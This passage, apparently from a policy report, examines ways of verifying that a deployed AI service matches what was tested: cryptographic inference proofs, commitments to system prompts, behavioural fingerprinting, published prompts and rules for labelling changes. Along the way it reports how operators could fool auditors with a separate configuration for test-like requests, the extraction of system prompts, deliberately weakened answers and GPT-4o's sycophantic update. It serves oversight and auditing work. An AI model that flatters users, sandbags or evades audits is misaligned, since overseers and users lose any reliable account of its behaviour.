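An operator that serves its model in floating point therefore can't use FlashProve's strict check on the replies it sends. It could switch to serving the integer version, as Solberg did with Sable. In tests on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, Sable's integer version picked the same top word as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the 16-bit model's, while a common 8-bit format raised perplexity by 0.7%. With 32 simultaneous requests, Sable's version generated text at 79% of the 8-bit format's speed. But a Sable proof covers the entire reply, including the random sampling and the point where the model stopped.

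However, Sable's main proof is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the model's weights. The method therefore suits an auditor checking a company that serves an open model, but not an operator that wants to keep its weights secret.

Song takes the opposite approach and leaves the floating-point server alone. After each reply, the prover commits to the numbers that the server actually produced, and a random selection of steps is then up for proof, each of which has to fall within a rounding tolerance. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the proof covers k random samples, the chance of catching it is

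1 − (1 − σ)^k.

If half of the work is wrong and 105 samples are checked, a cheating provider escapes detection with probability 2^−105, so even 2^64 attempts would almost certainly fail. But the default threshold is one half, and Song acknowledges that a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth multiplies the number of samples, and the computation needed for proving, by about 6.6.

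Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also propose sampling instead of full proofs. Song's prototype is at an early stage. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and the proof that its newest version is zero-knowledge is unfinished.

### What the team proved in Lean

Cryptographic protocols often fail because of a subtle error in the argument for their security. To reduce this risk, FlashProve gives its proofs of completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. It also includes a slow verifier written in Lean, with a proof that this verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

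The fast verifier, written in C++, has no such guarantee. It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, which is good evidence but doesn't rule out a bug the tests missed. The team didn't formally verify the prover either, which matters more for secrecy than for soundness. A faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but if it generated its masking values badly, it could leak the weights through proofs that pass every check. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof could reveal something about the weights, a risk this version doesn't address.

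Help Net Security notes that FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that the team doesn't guarantee that the three match. A person has to read the Lean statements and decide whether they express the paper's claims. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes this as a basic limitation of formal verification, and says a reviewer may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean for a full protocol.

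Anthropic has not announced any deployment and labels the code an unmaintained research artifact. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that no laboratory, including Anthropic, currently plans to use it.

### Keeping the system prompt in the witness

In the arrangement Infobae describes, the checker has the model's fingerprint, the question and the answer. The model's architecture is public, and only the weights are secret. A system prompt reaches the model as text in front of the user's question, so the operator would probably have to show the checker the new prompt for a FlashProve check of the 3 March assistant.

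Mathematically, the prompt could move from the public statement to the secret witness, provided the public statement contained a commitment to it. Song's design does this with a single identifier that commits the provider to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The user supplies the visible request, and the proof covers the assembled input, including the hidden parts. Everything except the weights is small enough for each proof to process in full. A reply generated with the old prompt would then fail verification against the new configuration's identifier.

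The filter is harder to handle because Song excludes content from other models, such as external classifiers, and suggests giving each of those models its own commitment. If the filter on 3 March was a separate model, the operator would need a second proof that the filter had examined the request and allowed it, and a rule that ties both proofs to the same conversation.

As Ticong points out, customers need to get the identifier, like the operator's public key, from somewhere other than the service they are checking. A public log could provide it. The proof would link the log entry to a particular reply, which the log can't do.

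### Three statements about 3 March

A proof about the change can be much smaller than a proof of a reply, because it only has to compare the contents of two records, while a proof of a reply has to cover a long calculation. Nobody seems to have published a system that does this, so the proving times below are rough estimates. They use Solberg's figure of 2.8 microseconds to prove one step of a hash function, which processes 64 bytes. That figure comes from a single GPU and excludes fixed overhead and the extra work of making the proof zero-knowledge, both of which would increase it.

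Write C for a commitment in record 117 and C′ for the corresponding one in record 118, with salts s and s′.

**"The weights are unchanged."** With d for the digest of the weights, the statement is:

There exist d, s and s′ such that C = H(s ‖ d) and C′ = H(s′ ‖ d).

If the operator reused the salt, C and C′ are identical and nobody needs a proof. With fresh salts, the proof involves two hashes of about 64 bytes each, or a few microseconds of work, regardless of the model's size.

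**"Only the prompt and the filter differ."** The operator makes the same statement for each of the other six components, which takes 12 hashes if it committed to digests throughout. It can also prove something vaguer. If d₁ to d₈ are the old digests and d′₁ to d′₈ the new ones, it can prove that

the number of components i with dᵢ ≠ d′ᵢ is at most 2

without revealing which two. Users would learn that the change was limited, while attackers wouldn't learn that the filter was one of the things that changed. This is still cheap, at 16 hashes and a few comparisons.

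**"The new prompt still contains a required clause."** Suppose that a regulator requires the sentence "Never recommend a dose of a prescription drug." Call it q, with length m. The statement is:

There exist a prompt t, a salt s′ and a position j such that C′ = H(s′ ‖ t) and the m characters of t starting at position j are q.

The proof has to hash the entire prompt, which takes about 313 steps and just under a millisecond for a prompt of 20,000 characters. Finding the clause at a hidden position adds some work, but the total is still tiny compared with the nine seconds a FlashProve request takes. If the operator had committed to each paragraph separately, it could simply open the one containing the clause.

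These statements take little compute to prove because the prover never has to run the model, but they are narrow. A proof that the clause is still there word for word doesn't rule out an addition after it, such as "unless the user says they are a nurse". Behaviour can also change greatly while the weights stay the same. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* gives the example of Claude Fable, where a classifier on top of the model triggered deliberately weakened answers. And "only these components differ" refers to the eight components in the record, so it gives no assurance about anything the operator left off the list.

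Proving a statement takes much more computation when the prover has to process the weights. An operator must renew a FlashProve commitment after 16 million requests, and the new one would presumably look different even if the weights were the same. To show that both commitments are to the same weights, the operator might hash all the weights inside a proof. For Maverick's roughly 200 gigabytes, this would take at least 2.4 hours at Solberg's speed. An operator could do that once every few months, and there may be quicker methods, but hashing the weights this way takes about a billion times the work of comparing two digests.

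### Proving a test score

Statements about behaviour, such as "the new configuration answers at least 90% of these questions correctly", take the most computation to prove, because the prover has to run the model on every question inside the proof. Solberg's account of the field includes zkCNN, which Liu, Xie and Zhang used in 2021 to prove both the predictions and the accuracy of convolutional networks, a type often used to classify images. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to language models. The developer commits to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, before an auditor chooses the evaluation, so the developer cannot pick weights that happen to suit the test.

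FlashProve's default of one checked token per request is less limiting here because a multiple-choice answer needs only one token. A test of 1,000 questions, each filling the 1,024-token window, would take about 2.6 hours to prove on one H100. The auditor would receive nearly 19 gigabytes of proofs and need another 4.7 hours to check them on 24 threads. That is feasible for a major change, though the score would be for the integer version of the model. Anthropic lists a related aim of letting outside evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

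### Why no proof can show that a change is safe

Each of these statements has an exact test R that a computer can run, such as checking whether two digests are equal or counting correct answers. "The new policy is no less safe than the old one" has no such test. Someone first has to replace it with a statement that a computer can evaluate, and the proof will then be about that replacement.

Whether the looser filter of 3 March passes depends on that choice. If the test required the new filter to block at least as many requests from a fixed list as the old one did, the new filter would fail, since the operator loosened it on purpose. But the change could still be an improvement if the old filter had mostly been blocking harmless questions, as Anthropic concluded about its biology filter. If the test instead counted only dangerous requests chosen by experts, the new filter might pass and still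 let through a dangerous request that the experts hadn't thought of.

A stronger version would cover every possible request, such as "no input of up to 1,024 tokens gets the system to explain how to make this poison". Even if someone could define "explain" exactly, nobody could run every input. A model with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens has more than 10^5,300 possible inputs of that length, and there is no known shortcut for models of this size.

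An operator might also let another AI model decide, by committing to a judge model and proving that it rated the new policy "no less safe". That statement is exact, so a system like FlashProve could in principle prove it. But the judge might be wrong, or the operator might have tried 20 judges and committed to the most lenient one. The regulator would be mathematically certain of the judge's output but would still have to decide whether to believe it.

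Faster provers won't change this, because the hard part is choosing R, not computing it. They would, however, reduce the time needed to prove the results of many different tests, including tests the operator didn't choose.

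## Testing from outside and publishing the text instead

An outsider who picks the tests doesn't have to wait for the operator to build a prover, buy enclaves or sign anything. All the other evidence in the 3 March case depends on the operator to write the record, load the enclave and run the prover. A company with nothing to hide will do these things most readily, but one that loosened a filter to cut costs can decline, so the evidence is most likely to be missing where outsiders most need it.

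That is the best argument for the fourth view, under which outsiders measure the system's behaviour and operators publish their prompts and policies wherever they can. Tests can also detect changes that the operator hasn't noticed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's server faults of 2025 went undetected for weeks. Anthropic couldn't have signed a record of faults it didn't know about, but a daily outside test might have caught them.

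### Whether a name keeps leading to the same system

To apply a test result from February in June, an outsider needs a name that leads to the same system in both months. Ristea and Mavroudis call this property referential stability. Their definition involves an identifier *i*, such as a model name, a resolution *r*, which is the procedure that leads from the name to a configuration, and a context *C*, meaning the times, places and users for which someone wants to rely on the name. The reference is stable if

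r(i; c) = s for every observation c in C,

where *s* is always the same configuration. Git, the program that most software developers use to track versions of their files, offers both stable and unstable names. It names each saved version, or commit, by a digest of its contents, so that name stays fixed. A branch name such as "main" moves on whenever somebody adds a commit.

Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim about a system *bound* if the name in it is stable throughout the context in which people will use the claim. "The assistant refuses 98% of dangerous requests" may stay true of the February configuration, but after 3 March nobody can use the product's name to find that configuration and check the claim.

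OpenAI's older programming interface returns a short code called system_fingerprint with each answer, which its documentation says identifies the configuration that served the request. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. They used one account, one prompt, a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed.

| Model name, steadiest first | Share of the commonest code | Different codes |
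|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The dated names are supposed to denote fixed versions. But even for the most stable of them, two answers picked at random from the two months would have the same code less than a fifth of the time.

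A new code doesn't have to mean new behaviour, though. The researchers held everything on their side constant, so the variation must come from OpenAI's side, but the cause could be the weights, the serving software or the type of chip. OpenAI doesn't publicly document exactly what the code depends on. A request that runs on different hardware might get a different code but the same answer, apart from an occasional word where the model's top choices were nearly tied. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed the codes, not the answers, and they define a reference as failing only when the name leads to *materially* different configurations. So the figures don't show that gpt-4o-2024-08-06 changed in any way that a user would notice.

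They do show that the code can't serve as a stable reference. An outsider who saw a new code on 3 March would have seen new codes all week. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer interface.

### Safety reports that outsiders can't match to a service

Abraham and Bucknall scored the nine companies in their review on 29 questions about topics such as versions, release notes and safety reports. The companies averaged 44% of the available points, with OpenAI at 62% and Meta at 22%. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

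Seven of the nine companies publish numerical safety results, so a lack of safety testing doesn't explain the low scores. But only Anthropic names the version it tested in a form that customers can request, and some of its figures are the highest across several internal versions. Outsiders can't match any of the nine companies' services to a published evaluation. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the programming interface offers versions with names like "gpt-5-2025-08-07", so an auditor can't tell which dated version produced the results. People who use a chatbot through its website know even less, because none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and a programming interface discloses which dated version the chatbot runs.

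A second review, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covered 13 providers: seven developers and six companies that host other developers' models. None fully documented which tested version a user-visible identifier refers to and which changes trigger new tests. The researchers also ran four small experiments on live systems. Behaviour varied between services that host DeepSeek V3, between languages within one service, and over 30 days of repeated questions. They couldn't attribute any of these differences to a cause, since no public record tied the services to a particular tested version.

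Abraham and Bucknall cite Replicate as evidence that companies could do better. Replicate identifies each deployment by its digest and keeps old versions available. A researcher who noted the digest in February can therefore request the same version in June and repeat the test, although the digest alone doesn't prove what the machine ran.

Outside testing also requires the operator's cooperation, because the operator controls access. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking. Only Cohere bans it outright, forbidding use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, and whether such a clause covers benchmarking depends on how broadly the company interprets it. Anthropic did cut off OpenAI's access under a clause of this kind in July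 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test systems in good faith, along with rules on when operators must disclose a change.

### Recognising a model by its habits

If the operator supplies no reliable name, an outsider can try to recognise the system by its behaviour. For example, a language model asked to pick a random number from a list tends to favour certain numbers, and different models favour different ones. A behavioural fingerprint is a record of many such tendencies, which a tester can compare with answers collected later or from another service.

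Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a test of this kind for relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models and may secretly substitute cheaper ones. The tester asks a trusted service five simple questions, such as a choice among letters, numbers or colours, 1,000 times each. The tester then asks the suspect service each question 50 times, for a total of 250 requests, and compares how often each answer came up. For each question, the comparison uses Pearson's chi-squared statistic,

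χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count,

where the expected counts are those that would result if both services had the same habits. A standard formula converts χ² into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large between two services that behave identically.

The five p-values then have to become one verdict. Averaging them would let four uninformative questions drown out one revealing question, so Miao and colleagues use

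T = average of tan(π(½ − p)).

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to this average, and a tiny one adds a very large number. If four questions give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.0001, T is about 637, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.0005. The plain average of the five p-values would be 0.4. The test raises an alarm when the combined p-value is 0.05 or less.

The researchers tried this on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and on all 240 ways of passing one off as another. For the four models they studied in most detail, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents. False alarms barely affect that success rate, because only one of the 16 comparisons behind each average involved the genuine model. If the test had wrongly flagged the genuine model 5% of the time, the average would have dropped by just 0.3 percentage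 points. The threshold of 0.05 allows a false alarm rate of about 5%, so running the test daily would produce around 18 false alarms a year.

### Watching one service for changes

Unlike a relay's customer, the auditor of the 3 March assistant has no second, trusted copy to compare it with, so the auditor has to compare the service's answers with its own past ones. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of relays, notes that such tracking can detect a change from the starting point but does not establish which model was running at the start. An auditor who first collected answers on 4 March could not use them to determine what was running on 3 March.

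The model also stayed the same on 3 March, and many fingerprints are designed to detect only a change of model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a test called IRIS that flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time but a small temperature change in the same model only 8% of the time. That low sensitivity is useful when testing for fraud by resellers, but an auditor looking for silent updates needs a test that also detects small changes.

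Miao and colleagues measured how their test reacts when the settings change but the model doesn't. They tried 26 changes, each on two or all four of their models, and ran 100 audits per combination. Minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, set off the alarm in at most 31% of audits of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Moderate ones, such as an instruction to answer in lower case, set it off in at least 99% of audits of DeepSeek Flash. Large changes always set it off for GPT-6 Sol, but some went undetected in all 100 audits of Claude or DeepSeek. So the new prompt on 3 March might well have raised an alarm, depending on the model and the wording. The looser filter almost certainly wouldn't have, because a request to pick a colour doesn't activate a medication filter. The auditor would have to ask about medication to detect that change.

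System prompts leave a clear trace in longer answers. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 288,000 answers from four models and found that, on average, the choice of prompt accounted for 24.4% of the variation between answers. It mattered most for maths word problems (42.9%) and hardly at all for a general-knowledge quiz (1.7%), where the right answer is the same whatever the prompt. With 25 questions, each asked three times, they could usually tell whether a service was using a copy of a given prompt. But they built the method to catch stolen prompts, and compared each copy with a prompt for a different task. An operator that deletes one safety rule makes a far smaller change, which the method might not detect.

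Chauvin and colleagues designed a test to detect any change to a model. At the lowest temperature, a model picks the word with the highest score. For most inputs, one word scores clearly higher than the rest, and a slight change to the weights doesn't alter the choice. For a few, which the researchers call border inputs, two words are practically tied, so the model alternates between them and the slightest change can determine which one it picks. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change disappears for ordinary inputs, but when two words are exactly tied, the signal from almost any small change grows without limit.

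The tester looks for border inputs by sending short random ones and keeping those that produce more than one answer. After that, 15 requests are enough for a check: five border inputs, three times each. A single input wouldn't do. If a model chooses evenly between two words, it gives the same word three times in a row with probability

2 × (½)³ = ¼

even when nothing has changed. The chance that this happens with all five inputs at once is (¼)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

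The researchers deliberately altered nine small open models, and the test gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one about 90% of the time. They then watched 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting shifts. Public release notes from the hosting company Together AI confirm one of them, a switch from a Mistral model to a larger successor. Two more may have been similar switches, and the causes of the other five are unknown. The analysis counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, so it would have left out a change that an operator reversed after three.

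The controlled experiments altered only the model's weights. A new system prompt should also disturb the ties, since it changes the text the model reads, but so might a harmless software upgrade. An auditor could reasonably use border inputs as an inexpensive first check and run a full set of safety questions whenever they detect a change. The method needs an interface that lets the tester set the temperature, which ordinary chatbot apps don't offer.

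### When the operator knows the questions

All these tests rely on the operator treating the auditor like any other user. But the operator reads every request, and 250 near-identical requests to pick a random colour are easy to spot. It could keep the 2 March configuration on one server and send every request that looks like a test there. Or it could adjust the new configuration until it gives the old answers to the questions auditors usually ask. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no test based on questions can catch an operator that has tuned its system to those questions, even if the auditor can send an unlimited number.

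One recommendation is to split the questions into two sets. The auditor publishes one so that anyone can repeat the test, and keeps the other private, replacing it from time to time. If the operator has adapted to the public set, the public answers stay the same while the private ones shift, which reveals the adaptation. The private requests should come from different accounts, locations and networks and should resemble normal use. Each private question is useful only for a limited time, because the operator can save it as soon as it arrives. *KBF* (2026) describes a way to keep producing new ones, using facts at the edge of what a model knows, where each model has its own stable pattern of right and wrong answers. Software can generate more of these questions as needed.

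An auditor can miss a change even if the operator isn't trying to hide it. If the operator gave the new prompt to 1% of accounts at first, an auditor would need about 300 accounts to have a 95% chance that at least one of them was affected.

Still, to beat the tests deliberately, an operator has to build a detector for auditors, maintain an old configuration for them and keep colleagues quiet about it. Most silent updates probably involve none of this, only an operator editing a prompt and not announcing it. Ristea and Mavroudis expect a well-designed fingerprint to show such changes eventually, and they would use it for continuous monitoring. They would require attestation for decisions where the operator has a strong motive to conceal a change.

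### Publishing the prompt

When an operator publishes its system prompt, outsiders can compare the old and new versions directly instead of inferring a change from the answers. In the 3 March case, doctors, parents and researchers could then decide for themselves whether "safety-relevant" was the right label, which no commitment would let them do.

A few companies had begun publishing their system prompts by mid-2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, compared seven developers. Anthropic had published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and had promised to log changes to them. xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub after an unauthorised edit in May 2025 made Grok raise South African politics in unrelated conversations. OpenAI and Google disclosed nothing about the prompts of their leading systems. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI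 released model weights, which let others write their own prompts, but didn't disclose the prompts used in their own services.

GitHub keeps a history of each file, which shows every line added or removed, in order, with a name and a date. Each commit's identifier depends on the identifier of the one before it, so the history works much like the operator's chain of signed records. The owner can likewise rewrite all of it unnoticed unless someone has kept a copy. The dates are no more reliable, because they come from the committer's computer.

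More importantly, a file on GitHub isn't connected to the servers that run the assistant. The operator could edit the prompt and forget to update the file, or add a second set of instructions that it never publishes. Publication can be incomplete without any bad intent. According to the institute, Anthropic's published prompts didn't apply to its programming interface, and the programmer Simon Willison found that they left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

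Outsiders can compare a published prompt with whatever prompt text they can get the chatbot to reveal. If the operator also sells access to the model without its usual prompt, outsiders can add the published text themselves and compare the answers with those of the public chatbot. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, since the chatbot might run a different version of the model or have extra filters.

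The operator can offer much better evidence if it already files signed records. If it publishes the salt along with the prompt, anyone can check that the prompt matches the commitment in record 118. If an enclave also checked the prompt against that commitment before loading it, readers would know that the published text is the text the enclave used.

### What operators stand to lose

Operators have legitimate reasons for not publishing everything. Chen and colleagues describe the system prompt as a new kind of intellectual property. A company may spend months turning a general model into a good legal or medical assistant, and a competitor can copy the result without doing that work. Chen and colleagues also cite studies in which attackers extracted prompts from commercial systems more than 80% of the time. This weakens the case for secrecy, since a determined competitor can probably get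 the prompt anyway. But it also explains why companies worry, and publishing the prompt would spare competitors the small effort of extracting it.

Security is a better reason not to publish, especially for filters. A public version history would have shown attackers on 3 March which rule the operator had loosened. Some prompts also contain instructions against a current form of abuse, and these stop working once the abusers read them. An operator could publish the rest of the prompt and show those passages only to auditors.

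Abraham and Bucknall also expect companies to resist stricter disclosure rules for more ordinary reasons. The rules would cost money, expose companies to more audits and limit their freedom to change a product quickly. An operator that tests 20 versions of a prompt in a week would have to publish all 20, or publish one and mislead the users who got the others.

How much an operator loses by publishing its prompts depends on what else it has. Anthropic evidently found it acceptable to publish its chatbot prompts, but anyone who copies them still doesn't have its model weights. A small company that sells a clever prompt on top of someone else's model has much more to lose.

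## Whether the label given to a change can be trusted

Record 118 carries the label "safety-relevant". If the operator had written "routine" instead, the signature, receipt and timestamp would have been just as valid, and the enclave would have loaded the same prompt.

Operators have reasons to label a change "routine" rather than "safety-relevant". The "safety-relevant" label may oblige them to repeat tests or delay a release, and it attracts journalists and attackers. Only two of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall scored flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. But many wrong labels will probably be honest mistakes, because operators have to choose a label before they know how the change will turn out, and because people disagree about what "safety-relevant" means.

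Supporters of signed public logs can accept some doubtful labels because each one stays on file as evidence against the company that signed it. Supporters of outside testing think an untested label is worth little. Its value depends first on the rule used to assign it.

### Three rules for classifying a change

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague legal terms such as "material change" with triggers that each start a different duty:

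- A *capability trigger* fires when a change moves benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters what the system refuses on a fixed set of safety questions, or adds a dangerous ability. The operator must then repeat the full safety evaluation.
- A *drift trigger* fires when the answers to a large set of fixed prompts shift past a threshold. The operator must update its documentation.
- A *component trigger* fires whenever the operator alters a part of the deployment around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the tools. The operator must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

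The 3 March change sets off the component trigger, which can be checked without measuring anything. Whether it also sets off the capability trigger depends on the safety questions, because loosening the medication filter changes the refusals only if some of those questions concern medication. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, reject the idea of disclosing every change, because it would bury users in notices that tell them little. They have the company choose a list of measurements when it deploys a system, and disclose an update only if

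Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε,

where m(t₀) is the list of results at deployment, m(tᵢ) is the same list after update *i*, Δ is a measure of the distance between them, and ε is a threshold that suits the setting. If an update pushes the system below a level fixed in advance, the company has to go further and reassess the system or withdraw the update.

Suppose the operator tracks two figures for medication questions. After 3 March the assistant refuses 96% of dangerous requests, down from 98% at deployment, and answers 92% of harmless ones, up from 80%. Adding the two differences gives Δ = 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14. The operator must disclose the change if ε is 0.10 but not if it is 0.15. Most of the distance comes from the improvement on harmless requests, although the rule lets a company give more weight to deterioration.

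The rule always compares with the day of deployment, so small changes in one direction add up until they cross the threshold. But a change back towards the starting point can go unreported. If the operator had tightened the filter in January and loosened it again on 3 March, Δ might be close to zero, even though users would notice a clear difference from the day before.

Averages can also hide important changes in a system's behaviour. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a hypothetical system that helps doctors triage stroke patients. After an update, the system is slightly more accurate overall, but it recommends transfer to another hospital more often for some elderly patients. Doctors used to the old behaviour would need to know about this change.

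Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, classifies a change by its effect on existing test results. The evaluator declares in advance how far each result depends on each component. The default effects are:

| Dependence on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
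| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

A result marked "retest" can support the current authorisation only until a deadline, while one marked "invalid" no longer supports the claim. The auditor's February test of medication answers depends critically on the filter. If the 3 March change counts as minor, the auditor has to repeat that test, and if it counts as major, the February result is invalid. A test of the assistant's arithmetic, which hardly depends on the filter, would not need repeating after a minor filter change.

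Evaluators can't get around the scheme by declaring no dependencies, because any change larger than a patch then requires a retest. The scheme doesn't model the effect of many patches in a row, so Srivastava advises organisations to set their own limit. It has not yet been validated empirically.

The rules disagree even about small edits:

| Rule | A corrected typo in the prompt | The 3 March change |
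|---|---|---|
| Abraham and Bucknall | Disclose | Disclose, and re-evaluate if refusals shift far enough |
| Ferrario and Hatherley | Nothing, unless the measurements move | Disclose if ε is 0.10, not if it is 0.15 |
| Srivastava | Review any result that depends critically on the prompt | Repeat or discard the February test |

An operator that wants to avoid drawing attention to a change can choose convenient safety questions, set a high ε or call the change "minor". The component trigger gives the operator the least discretion, because anyone can compare the commitments in records 117 and 118 and see that the filter changed. It is also the crudest trigger, since it treats a typo and a deleted safety rule alike. A public log could reasonably use the component trigger to decide which changes operators must record, and measurements to decide how prominently they must announce them.

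### What the law counts as a modification

The EU AI Act defines a narrower category, "substantial modification", in point 23 of its definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. The term covers a change to a system already on the market or in use that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or modify the purpose for which the system was assessed.

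Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements, which range from risk management to human oversight and cybersecurity, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, which *Recital 128* of the Act describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". In Ferrario and Hatherley's summary, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and documented it. An engineer rewriting a prompt by hand isn't automatic adaptation, so the operator probably couldn't use this exception for the 3 March change. It could still argue that it had foreseen the change in its assessment, which would take the change outside the definition of a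 substantial change.

That gives companies a reason to cover many possible changes in the first assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice for providers. For example, a company might declare in advance that it will adjust a filter's threshold within a wide range, and then loosen the filter without reassessment.

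The question may not arise for a general-purpose assistant, because the definition compares a changed system with the one that was assessed, and CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment. The same edit could still matter to the operator's customers. A company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of the assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and Punzi and colleagues note that it then has final responsibility for compliance. The company would have to judge whether the 3 March change had substantially modified its product, perhaps without knowing that the change had happened.

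CERRE also describes a hospital where a correct label would still mislead. One system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and two others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetics and to set alarm levels on the ward. The company behind the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. The update improves the estimates for elderly patients and, considered alone, is probably not a substantial modification. But the other two systems now receive scores in a range that nobody tested them on, and the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed them.

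None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment to the Act, which took effect on 27 July, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. If a developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law doesn't define "material modification", as Zhu notes in *Silent Revision* (2026). This duty doesn't apply when a developer loosens a filter without changing the framework.

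### A changed policy digest as a warning

The EU rule on logging comes closer to requiring a change record. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically. Paragraph 2 requires the logs to be suitable for (a) identifying situations that may lead to a risk or a substantial modification, (b) helping the provider monitor the system after its release, and (c) monitoring how the system operates.

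Marques's *An IETF profile for AI agent compliance receipts* describes an Internet-Draft that bases an automatic check on this article. Each signed receipt for an AI agent's action contains a digest of the policy in force. When two receipts have the same issuer, family of action and risk class but different policy digests, the checking software flags a possible substantial modification. A person then decides whether the change was substantial in the legal sense.

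Marques bases the check on Article 12(2)(c) and describes that provision as a duty to detect substantial modifications. However, substantial modifications appear in point (a), and the article specifies what a system's logs must make possible, not what an operator must detect. The mechanism would work equally well under point (a), but a company that copied the reference into its compliance file would cite the wrong provision.

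Leaving the final decision to a person is sensible, but the check can miss changes. It would catch the 3 March change if the policy digest covers the filter's rules, but it would miss new weights installed under an unchanged policy. It would also miss a policy change if the operator altered the risk class at the same time, because the software compares only receipts of the same class.

The draft's method also conflicts with salting. If the operator hashed the policy with a fresh salt for each receipt, every pair of receipts would look like a candidate, so the operator would have to reuse one salt until the policy changed.

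### The label GPT-4o would have had

OpenAI would probably have labelled its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 "routine" in a signed log, because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI said its automated tests looked good and a small trial with users went well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

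The component trigger wouldn't have corrected the label, because Abraham and Bucknall's list covers the parts around the model but not its weights. Under this trigger, OpenAI would have had to disclose Sunday night's emergency edit to the system prompt, but not the retrained model that made the edit necessary. The drift trigger might have caught the update, since a model that flatters people does so in answer to many kinds of question. That would have depended largely on whether the fixed prompts included personal problems and half-baked ideas or were mostly about facts and code.

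Ferrario and Hatherley's threshold has the same problem. A distance between two lists of measurements can't reveal a change in something that wasn't measured. Under Srivastava's table, a retrained model would have counted as at least a minor change, so OpenAI would have had to repeat every test that depended critically on the weights, but the results would presumably have looked good again.

Any rulebook for change labels should therefore treat new weights as safety-relevant by default, whatever the tests suggest. Companies retrain their models far less often than they edit prompts, so this would add few notices. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to label a change as safety-relevant even though it sincerely considered the change minor, and people who noticed the flattery that weekend would have had an obvious place to look for the cause.

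### How fully developers describe their own changes

Zhu's *Silent Revision* offers some evidence on how companies describe changes when outsiders can check the description. It covers twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, which are the public documents that set out when a model would be too dangerous to train or release. Zhu compared successive versions commitment by commitment, then looked for each change in the developer's changelog or announcement. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company.

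For eight revisions, the developers had published an account that could be compared with the text. These revisions contained 392 material changes. The accounts missed 118 of them entirely. For another 134, they mentioned the general area but not what had changed or in which direction. This gives two rates:

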